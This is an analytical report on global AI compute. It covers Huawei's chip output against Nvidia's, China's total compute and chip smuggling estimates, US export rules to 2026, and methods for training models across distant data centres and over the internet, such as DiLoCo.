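Epoch AI's total for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips that year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. That is about four times as many chips, each about seven times as fast, for about 25 times as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has a similar estimate, with Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

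The comparison probably overstates Huawei's supply of training chips. Half of its 2026 chips are 950PRs, whose memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Huawei designed them for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little data from memory. Without them, about 490,000 H100-equivalents remain.

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and split the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

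gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026 that comes to 73 × 2.7, or roughly 200. In 2028 it is 11 × 9, or roughly 100. Chinese memory production grows quickly over those two years, while Nvidia's chips pull further ahead of Huawei's, so extra memory helps Huawei less and less. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its domestic suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

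Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030 in both chip speed and total output. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the peak speed of the B200, which arrived in late 2024. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster roadmap, with a sevenfold gain over two generations. Some of that gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which may help inference more than training. Huawei also plans to start stacking layers of circuits in 2030, which it calls LogicFolding, but Nvidia reportedly plans to do this in 2028.

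In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia's 23 million in 2026. The four-year gap in output is therefore closer to an optimistic estimate for Huawei than a pessimistic one, though forecasts that depend on unbuilt factories could be well off.

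### The view from above: Horinger

Estimates of chip production don't show where the chips went. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. AI servers produce so much heat that a building's rooftop cooling equipment can be used to estimate roughly how much power it can use. They measured the type, size and number of cooling units and excluded one zone of the campus that had too few units for AI chips. Four densely cooled buildings remained, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

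Three of the four seem to be running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured ghost images of the tower fans, which means the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000).

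SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, according to Cottier and Bye, who searched the country's main data-centre regions. The images can't show which chips are inside, so the estimate depends heavily on the sales figures. But the estimate would have to be more than ten times too low for Horinger to match Colossus 2, and even the top of the interval is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

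### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

China has to import or rent the chips it can't make, and the rules on doing so have changed nearly every year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* give dates for most of the early changes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the abandoned worldwide scheme.

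| Date | US step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips by arithmetic speed and link bandwidth | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, whose slower links met the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on arithmetic speed | A800 and H800 sales ended, and Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's speed |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Chinese companies lived off their stockpile |
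| January 2025 | A licensing scheme for the whole world, the AI Diffusion Rule | The government announced in May that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction | Beijing restricted H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | A few companies received small shipments |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips that foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

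The January 2026 change followed President Trump's announcement the month before that the US would allow H200 sales to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, had presumed it would refuse applications for such chips. The new rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The B200's is about 36,000, which is over the limit. Sales of a product to China may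 not exceed half of its US sales, a US laboratory has to test each shipment, and buyers have to screen the people who use the chips remotely.

Hardly any H200s reached China for several months. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had shipped (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then got about 10,000 each, Deccan Chronicle reported in August (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

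That stock equals about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in H100-equivalents, so in late 2026 one of the largest limits on Chinese compute was a decision by the Chinese government. That makes the US controls hard to judge from Chinese results alone, because part of the shortage is now voluntary.

The export controls used to exclude renting. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. In November 2026 BIS announced the new rule as a way to stop companies getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*,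 2026).

Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those that train frontier models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for US-owned buyers. Companies can comment until January, and BIS may still change the rule.

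### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up the chips from every source in early 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
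| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth to a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold by then. A companion ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is accurate to within a factor of ten.

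**Legal purchases** are the best-documented source, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. They include about 198,000 A100s bought before the first controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, already had about 1,000 AI chips in 2019 and later spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. The A800 and H800 added about 237,000 chips in a single year. By far the largest purchase was 1.5 million H20s, but their arithmetic is so slow that they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. They do have fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may run a finished model better than an H100.

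**Smuggling** is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's smuggling study estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of the two approaches it combined starts from indictments and press investigations into chips that left legitimate channels, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. One is an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. If it is 80%, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and if it is 10%, about 2.8 million, before any allowance for false allegations.

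The other approach multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their sales. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of about 700,000, against 530,000 from the reported cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. At the prices in the reported cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. This gap makes large-scale smuggling more credible but is only weak evidence for the total. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower mainly because it assumes fewer of Nvidia's newer, faster chips.

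**Renting abroad** is the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk ran a simulation with guesses for the known projects and added a margin for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a ByteDance cluster that Oracle operates in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since chips in one foreign data centre exchange data with each other there, and only instructions, training data and the finished model have to cross the sea. Rented chips were therefore probably a good substitute for owned ones, and the November 2026 rule now threatens more than a third of ChinaTalk's total.

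### One good run, or many labs

These figures can test RAND's argument that export controls hurt a country's AI industry more than they hurt any single training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.3 million H100-days. China's total compute could supply that in little more than a day if it could all be joined together, so the national total doesn't prevent a run of this size. Horinger alone could do the run in about seven weeks if its 105,000 910Cs reached the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported on a much smaller cluster.

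Experiments can take far more compute than final training runs. A lab that gave final runs a tenth of its R&D compute, roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, and made one run of 10^26 FLOP a year would need 33 million H100-days, or about 90,000 H100s working all year. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents could support about thirty such labs, but only if nobody used any of them to serve customers. For runs of 10^27 FLOP, each lab would need 900,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025, and China could support three labs.

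A follower can get by with fewer experiments than OpenAI, so the figures of thirty and three are probably too low, but the growth of final runs works in the other direction. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 chips and cites forecasts of millions of chips for a single model by 2030. Horinger would need about 16 months for a run of 10^27 FLOP, well over the six months developers usually accept. RAND's allowance of one competitive run therefore holds only while the leaders' runs are small enough for the largest Chinese cluster, or for several clusters working together.

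Chinese labs describe their shortages similarly. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told Chinese media that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes similar caution among Chinese technology leaders that month.

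Labs have an interest in blaming their chips, because it excuses a weaker model and helps them argue for more money or looser rules. But what buyers pay supports the complaint. Smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and few companies would pay that if they could get the same compute legally at home. The premium also shows that money can still buy more compute, though less per dollar and from sellers who may be gone when a server breaks.

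### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The usual objection to the controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese labs have published. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

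Nvidia improved its software over many years because leading AI labs pushed its chips to their limits and reported what broke. If Chinese labs have to use Ascends, Huawei gets the same kind of feedback, and Epoch AI thinks this could make its chips improve faster than one would expect from their specifications. Huawei got little of this feedback before the controls tightened. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, five times the 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that Huawei made.

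It is harder to say how much of the growth the controls caused. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and its refusal to let in the H200s shows that it will accept a shortage to get one. A ban on Nvidia's chips also gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on lithography machines and HBM stops Huawei from serving them all. Huawei nearly doubled its production between 2025 and 2026, but much of that depended on foreign memory it had stockpiled or smuggled.

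The objection is strongest for the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 alone would be four to six times China's entire stock in ChinaTalk's count. China would still be well behind the US, but the US could no longer constrain its industry by refusing to sell it chips.

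## Training one model across distant data centres

A developer may have enough good chips for a training run, but not all at one site. Its largest site may hold 100,000 when the run needs 300,000, and the rest may be in buildings hundreds of kilometres away. If the company connects its sites with fibre-optic cables reserved for its own traffic, it can train one model on all of them at once. How much this slows training depends mainly on how often the sites exchange data, which is usually once per batch.

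### One step across several sites

Engineers divide the work between sites by giving each one different text, a method called data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model, and all the copies start out identical. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Each site takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power.
2. Its chips work out their adjustments to the parameters from that share. The full set, one number per parameter, is called the gradient.
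3. The sites send each other their gradients and average them, giving more weight to sites that handled more text.
4. Every site applies the same average to its copy of the model, so the copies are identical again when the next batch begins.

This kind of training is synchronous, because no site starts the next batch until it has the average. Apart from rounding, the average is what a single site would have calculated from the whole batch, so distance can slow training but doesn't make the finished model worse.

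Inside each site, the chips still divide up layers and matrix multiplications, as in any large run. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), Meta keeps the methods that need the most communication within one zone of a building, splits layers between zones, and splits only the training text between buildings. Much of the exchange between buildings can happen while the chips are busy, because they calculate the gradient from the last layer back to the first and can send the last layers' part while still working on the earlier ones.

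Nvidia has software that cuts the long-distance traffic further. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip ends up with one slice of the site's total. Each chip then exchanges only its slice with the other site and shares the result with the other chips at its own site. The cable between the sites therefore carries one gradient per site, however many chips each site has.

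### Bandwidth and latency

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, split the time needed to send a message into two parts:

time = M ÷ B + D ÷ v

M is the size of the message, B the bandwidth of the link, D the distance and v the speed of light in the fibre. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, or 1 km every 5 microseconds. Even a single bit therefore takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km.

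The first part usually matters more. For example, if a model has 400 billion parameters and the chips store each gradient number in 16 bits, the gradient is 6.4 trillion bits. If computing one step takes 6 seconds and the developer will accept 5% more time per step, the exchange has to finish in 0.3 seconds. Over 1,000 km, that requires a link of about 22 terabits (trillion bits) per second. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would need nearly 11 minutes for each step.

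A company can buy more bandwidth by lighting more fibre, but latency, the time a signal takes to travel, is harder to reduce. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air, cuts it by a third.

Large batches help with both. Doubling the batch doubles the computing in each step, but the gradient stays the same size because it still has one number per parameter. Exchanging it therefore takes half as long relative to the computing. This works up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra text barely improves the estimate of which way to adjust the parameters, and most of the extra computing is wasted.

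### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies this arithmetic to a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI took to be the largest run at the time. About 3.7 million Nvidia chips at 30% utilisation would finish the run in 100 days. They would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the largest US power station can produce.

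No single location has that much spare power, so the design places data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity. A 4,800 km ring of cable connects the data centres.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows about a quarter of a second of that for exchanging gradients. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Links of 6 petabits per second carry it in 0.19 seconds, and the trip round the ring brings the total to about 0.22 seconds. Even if computing stopped during every exchange, the run would take less than five extra days.

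Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It is still cheap next to everything else the developer has to buy:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of cable underground | $255 million |
| The fibre itself | $32 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data centre buildings | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

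The network in Epoch AI's design would cost $410 million, less than 0.2% of the cost of the buildings and chips. The real cost may be higher. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft alone had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres. That money probably pays for a much larger network with many uses, but even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the buildings and chips.

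The assumption about batch size is shakier. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research in which the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens, and Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent models in the tens of millions. If 63 million were the limit here too, each step would have only 0.27 seconds of computing, and a 0.22-second exchange that did not overlap with computing would stretch the run from 100 days to about 180. Tripling the bandwidth would cut the delay to about 33 days and add only about $300 million to the cost, but it would use most of the network capacity of the servers at the smallest site. The true delay is probably well below these figures, since larger datasets do seem to allow larger batches and some overlap is always possible.

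A mixture-of-experts model also has a large gradient for the amount of computing it does. Here each token uses only 4 trillion of the 72 trillion parameters, but the sites exchange gradients for all of them. A model that needed the same arithmetic but used all its parameters for every token would have 4 trillion parameters and a gradient one-eighteenth the size.

Epoch AI assumed the whole run was pre-training because that is the hardest case. In practice, developers would use much of the compute to generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, which require far less communication between sites. Most experiments are also small enough to fit at one site. Scattering chips therefore has little effect on most R&D compute, and the 5% figure applies only to the biggest runs.

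### What the tests found

Nvidia's own test is the most direct measurement. The company trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then again with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%, and the two sites together reached over 96% of the single site's speed.

A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice what a straight 1,000 km cable would need, because real cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay. Even if Epoch AI's ring were twice as slow as planned, the exchange would take only 0.24 seconds, so the extra delay isn't a serious problem for the design. The size of Nvidia's test is a bigger limitation, because frontier runs use more than thirty times as many chips. Nvidia also sells the hardware and would like customers to build more sites.

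Meta has trained models at full scale, but over shorter distances. It trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, probably no more than tens of kilometres apart, and has trained this way ever since. About 11% of the network traffic passes between buildings. Li and colleagues report high utilisation but give no figure for how much the distance slows training.

Li and colleagues simulated longer distances using Meta's real workloads. Raising the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to about 200 km of fibre, made each step 7% longer. When the network also lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay made each step 30% longer, because the sender has to detect the loss and resend the data across the whole distance. Links between Meta's regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as links within a building, so the quality of a long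 cable may matter more than its length. To deal with lost packets, Li and colleagues suggest sending some data twice or adding error-correcting codes.

Splitting the layers between sites can be faster than splitting the text. Meta's engineers got 49% more speed this way for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, on links with a sixteenth of the normal bandwidth. The traffic then depends on the amount of text in the batch and doesn't grow with the number of experts. But layers have to wait for one another, so this method is more sensitive to delay. In the simulation with lost packets, steps took nearly twice as long at a delay of 1,000 microseconds.

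Papavasileiou and colleagues at the fibre maker Corning got a much worse result. They simulated training GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 8,192 H100s split between two sites. With the sites 1,000 km apart, the run took about 26 times as long as with them side by side. On the older A100, which computes about a third as fast, the same separation made the run about 4 times as long. They recommend keeping sites within 10 to 100 km of each other.

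Nvidia's 96% comes from a different set-up from the simulation's. The simulated sites exchange the gradient separately for each layer, so each step incurs the travel time many times. Nvidia's software sends chunks that overlap with computing and does most of the adding up locally. The simulation also assumes that chips compute at peak speed, about twice the rate Nvidia reached, which leaves less computing time to overlap with the exchanges. Nvidia's measurement deserves more weight for a run organised as a developer would organise it, but the simulation shows how badly a run can go if engineers use software meant for one building over a longer distance without adapting it.

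### What companies have announced

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on groups of 4,096 of its own chips in several data centres, with a full copy of the model in each group. Google reported that its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. OpenAI later trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute and "we had to go to multicluster training", according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an OpenAI discussion of the run. Neither company has published how far apart the sites were, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, or how much speed it lost. Both developers found the method good enough for flagship models, though some of the sites may have been close together.

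Microsoft has made the largest claims. In November 2025 it announced that its new data centre in Atlanta was connected to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the linked sites will cut jobs from several months to weeks, and mentions 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some of it new and some bought years ago. It gives no measurements of training speed across the two sites. The Wisconsin campus was not complete until June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

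Earlier in 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said its network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. If two sites could use all of that capacity, they could exchange the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model in 0.08 seconds, which is fast enough. Exchanging the gradient of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take almost 3 seconds per step, so Microsoft would need a much bigger network to train it.

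Smaller customers can now buy the same thing ready-made. In October 2026 WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centres 83 km apart that work as one cluster over existing unused fibre (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). This too is a product launch, with no efficiency figures.

OpenAI has gone back to training at a single large site. It pre-trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and its largest training project so far, on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a Chinese business news report. By Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's current racks, 100,000 chips need about 270 megawatts. The Texas site is due to reach 1.2 gigawatts, so OpenAI could run a training project several times larger there before needing a second site.

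A single site is simpler to run. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) calls synchronous pre-training a "failure amplifier", because one late transfer can leave a whole cluster idle. OpenAI's new network software sends each transfer over hundreds of paths and switches away from a broken path within microseconds. Several links a minute failed during training without measurably slowing the run. But this result comes from the dense network inside a supercomputer, which has far more alternative paths than a ring of long cables between data centres.

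### Waiting for power

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that power, permits and construction times were pushing synchronous training at one site to its limit. GPT-6 Astra suggests that the limit was further away than they thought, though it may still come. Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a single US campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while a developer with sites across the country could assemble 2 to 45.

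The main reason to train across several sites is the long wait for enough electricity at one. In the US, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months, according to Epoch AI, and a new transmission line typically takes about ten years. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. The delay from training across distant sites is small compared with these waits. A developer who could start a 100-day run a year earlier by using several sites would still finish about nine months sooner, even with the pessimistic estimate that small batches add 80 days.

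Splitting training across sites doesn't automatically get a developer out of the queue for grid connections. The smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would draw about 300 megawatts, so all of them are over the 200-megawatt line. Staying below it would take more than 50 sites. Using the spare capacity of power stations that already have grid connections might save time. The grid is built for rare peaks, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that it has room for 76 gigawatts of data centres if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year. The largest spare capacity Epoch AI found in one place was about 780 megawatts, at a Maryland gas plant that stands idle most of the year, so a developer who wanted several gigawatts this way would have to use several places.

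Companies can also avoid the queue by generating their own power. xAI and Meta did this for the first stages of large sites, using hundreds of megawatts of generators. Epoch AI knew of no planned off-grid supply above one gigawatt. It expects developers to fill single sites first and to spread a training run across several only when they want more than about 10 gigawatts. Laying new cables between sites also causes delays, because a route through several states needs many permits. Epoch AI estimates the cost of construction but not the time it would take. Using existing spare fibre, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes as plentiful in the US, would avoid much of that delay.

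For a company with good chips and its own fibre, distance makes a training run a few percent longer and perhaps 1% to 4% more expensive. Low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally, needs much less bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a small model across four US regions.

Chinese developers have a different reason to join sites, which is that no single site has enough chips. Electricity is less of an obstacle because China has power lines that carry more than 10 gigawatts. The run of 10^27 FLOP that would take 16 months at Horinger would take under six months across Horinger and the two other Chinese sites of similar size, with a 5% loss. Slower chips help a little, because they take longer to compute and the sites can exchange data during that time.

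One developer would need access to all three sites and fast fibre between them. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a Chinese test of this kind, with 64 Ascend chips in three data centres and links of 3.2 terabits per second over 120 km. Horinger alone has more than 1,600 times as many chips.

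## Training over the ordinary internet

With dedicated fibre, a company can train across distant sites almost as fast as at a single site, but volunteers who pool their chips have only ordinary internet connections, and any of them can go offline without warning.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan call training distributed when one organisation coordinates chips in several distant places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and decentralised when a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge. People often confuse the two, and the same methods work for both. Full decentralisation was still an aim when they wrote in 2025, and the teams behind the largest internet runs still choose the model, the training text and the schedule.

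Ordinary internet links are too slow for machines to exchange updates after every training step, as they usually do. If a model has 10 billion parameters and each machine sends its update at one byte per parameter, each update is 80 billion bits and takes 800 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, needed about 23 seconds to compute a step. A machine that computed for 23 seconds and then sent an update for 800 would be computing less than 3% of the time. Sending an update every 100 steps would raise that share to 74%, and every 500 steps to 93%.

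Larger models make the problem far worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, with an exchange after every step.

### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the usual solution, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a way of training on data that stay on many people's own devices. With M groups of chips and H steps between exchanges, one round goes as follows:

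1. Every group starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each group trains its own copy for H steps on its own text, without contacting the others. Group m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. Each group works out how far its copy has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ
4. Each group compresses Δₘ and sends it.
5. The groups average what they receive: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M
6. They all apply the same outer update, θ_new = θ − α × Δ, and begin the next round from θ_new.

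If α is 1, the outer update averages the copies. The original DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' direction into the new update. This gave much better models than plain averaging.

The compression can be severe. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a variant called SparseLoCo, which divides Δₘ into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each group keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next round:

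sent = compress(Δₘ + 0.95 × kept)

newly kept = Δₘ + 0.95 × kept − sent

A small change that points the same way round after round therefore builds up until it is among the 64 largest and goes out.

DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but the groups still send everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 variant, spreads the burst out by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging each at a different step while the chips keep training.

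Both versions still make every group wait for the slowest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait. A central program collects parameter fragments from whichever groups are ready, combines them with more weight on groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A group that crashes can rejoin later from the current parameters.

### What infrequent exchange costs

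DiLoCo doesn't give exactly the same result as ordinary training, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and their average may be worse than any of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to two people descending parallel valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them. Developers can make up for the lower quality with more training, so researchers express it as wasted compute.

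More steps between exchanges waste more. Rahman fitted a formula to the published experiments:

share of compute kept = 1 − a × log₁₀(H)

The number a falls as models grow and is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. Such a model keeps about 91% of its compute with 50 steps between exchanges and about 87% with 500.

The number of groups matters more. Epoch AI interprets the scaling laws that Charles and colleagues published in 2025 to mean that a developer using eight groups instead of one needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a centralised one. That figure is uncertain because it extends a trend measured on a few groups to thousands.

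Larger models lose less, because the weights of copies trained on different text change in more similar directions. DiLoCo has matched or beaten ordinary training under some fixed compute budgets.

At very large scale, the benefit of tolerating failures can outweigh the lost compute. Google's team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year and calculated the share of cluster time spent on useful steps. With 2.4 million chips, the share was 40% in one synchronous group and 80% in eight decoupled groups, a doubling that outweighs a 1.5-fold penalty. With 300,000 chips, the share rose only from 80% to 96%, which is too little to offset that penalty. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

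### The runs so far

The table lists the main training runs over the internet, along with two models trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Hardware | Time spent computing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 machines | 82% | 32.7% |
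| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants' machines | No figure | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 160 B200s in 20 machines | 94.5% | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 82% | No figure |
| Teutonic-I (August 2026) | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Competitors' own | Not applicable | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | – | 65.6% |
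| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | – | 65.5% |

Covenant-72B is the largest finished run. Anyone with a machine containing eight B200s could join, and the blockchain network Bittensor paid participants in its own cryptocurrency. To guard against junk and copied updates, a program tested how much each update lowered the model's error, both on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. It penalised anyone whose update helped more on the other text. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 machines in each round.

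Covenant-72B matches what a well-equipped company could train in 2023. It narrowly beats Llama 2 70B on MMLU but trails it on several commonsense tests, and it was trained on little more than half as much text. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

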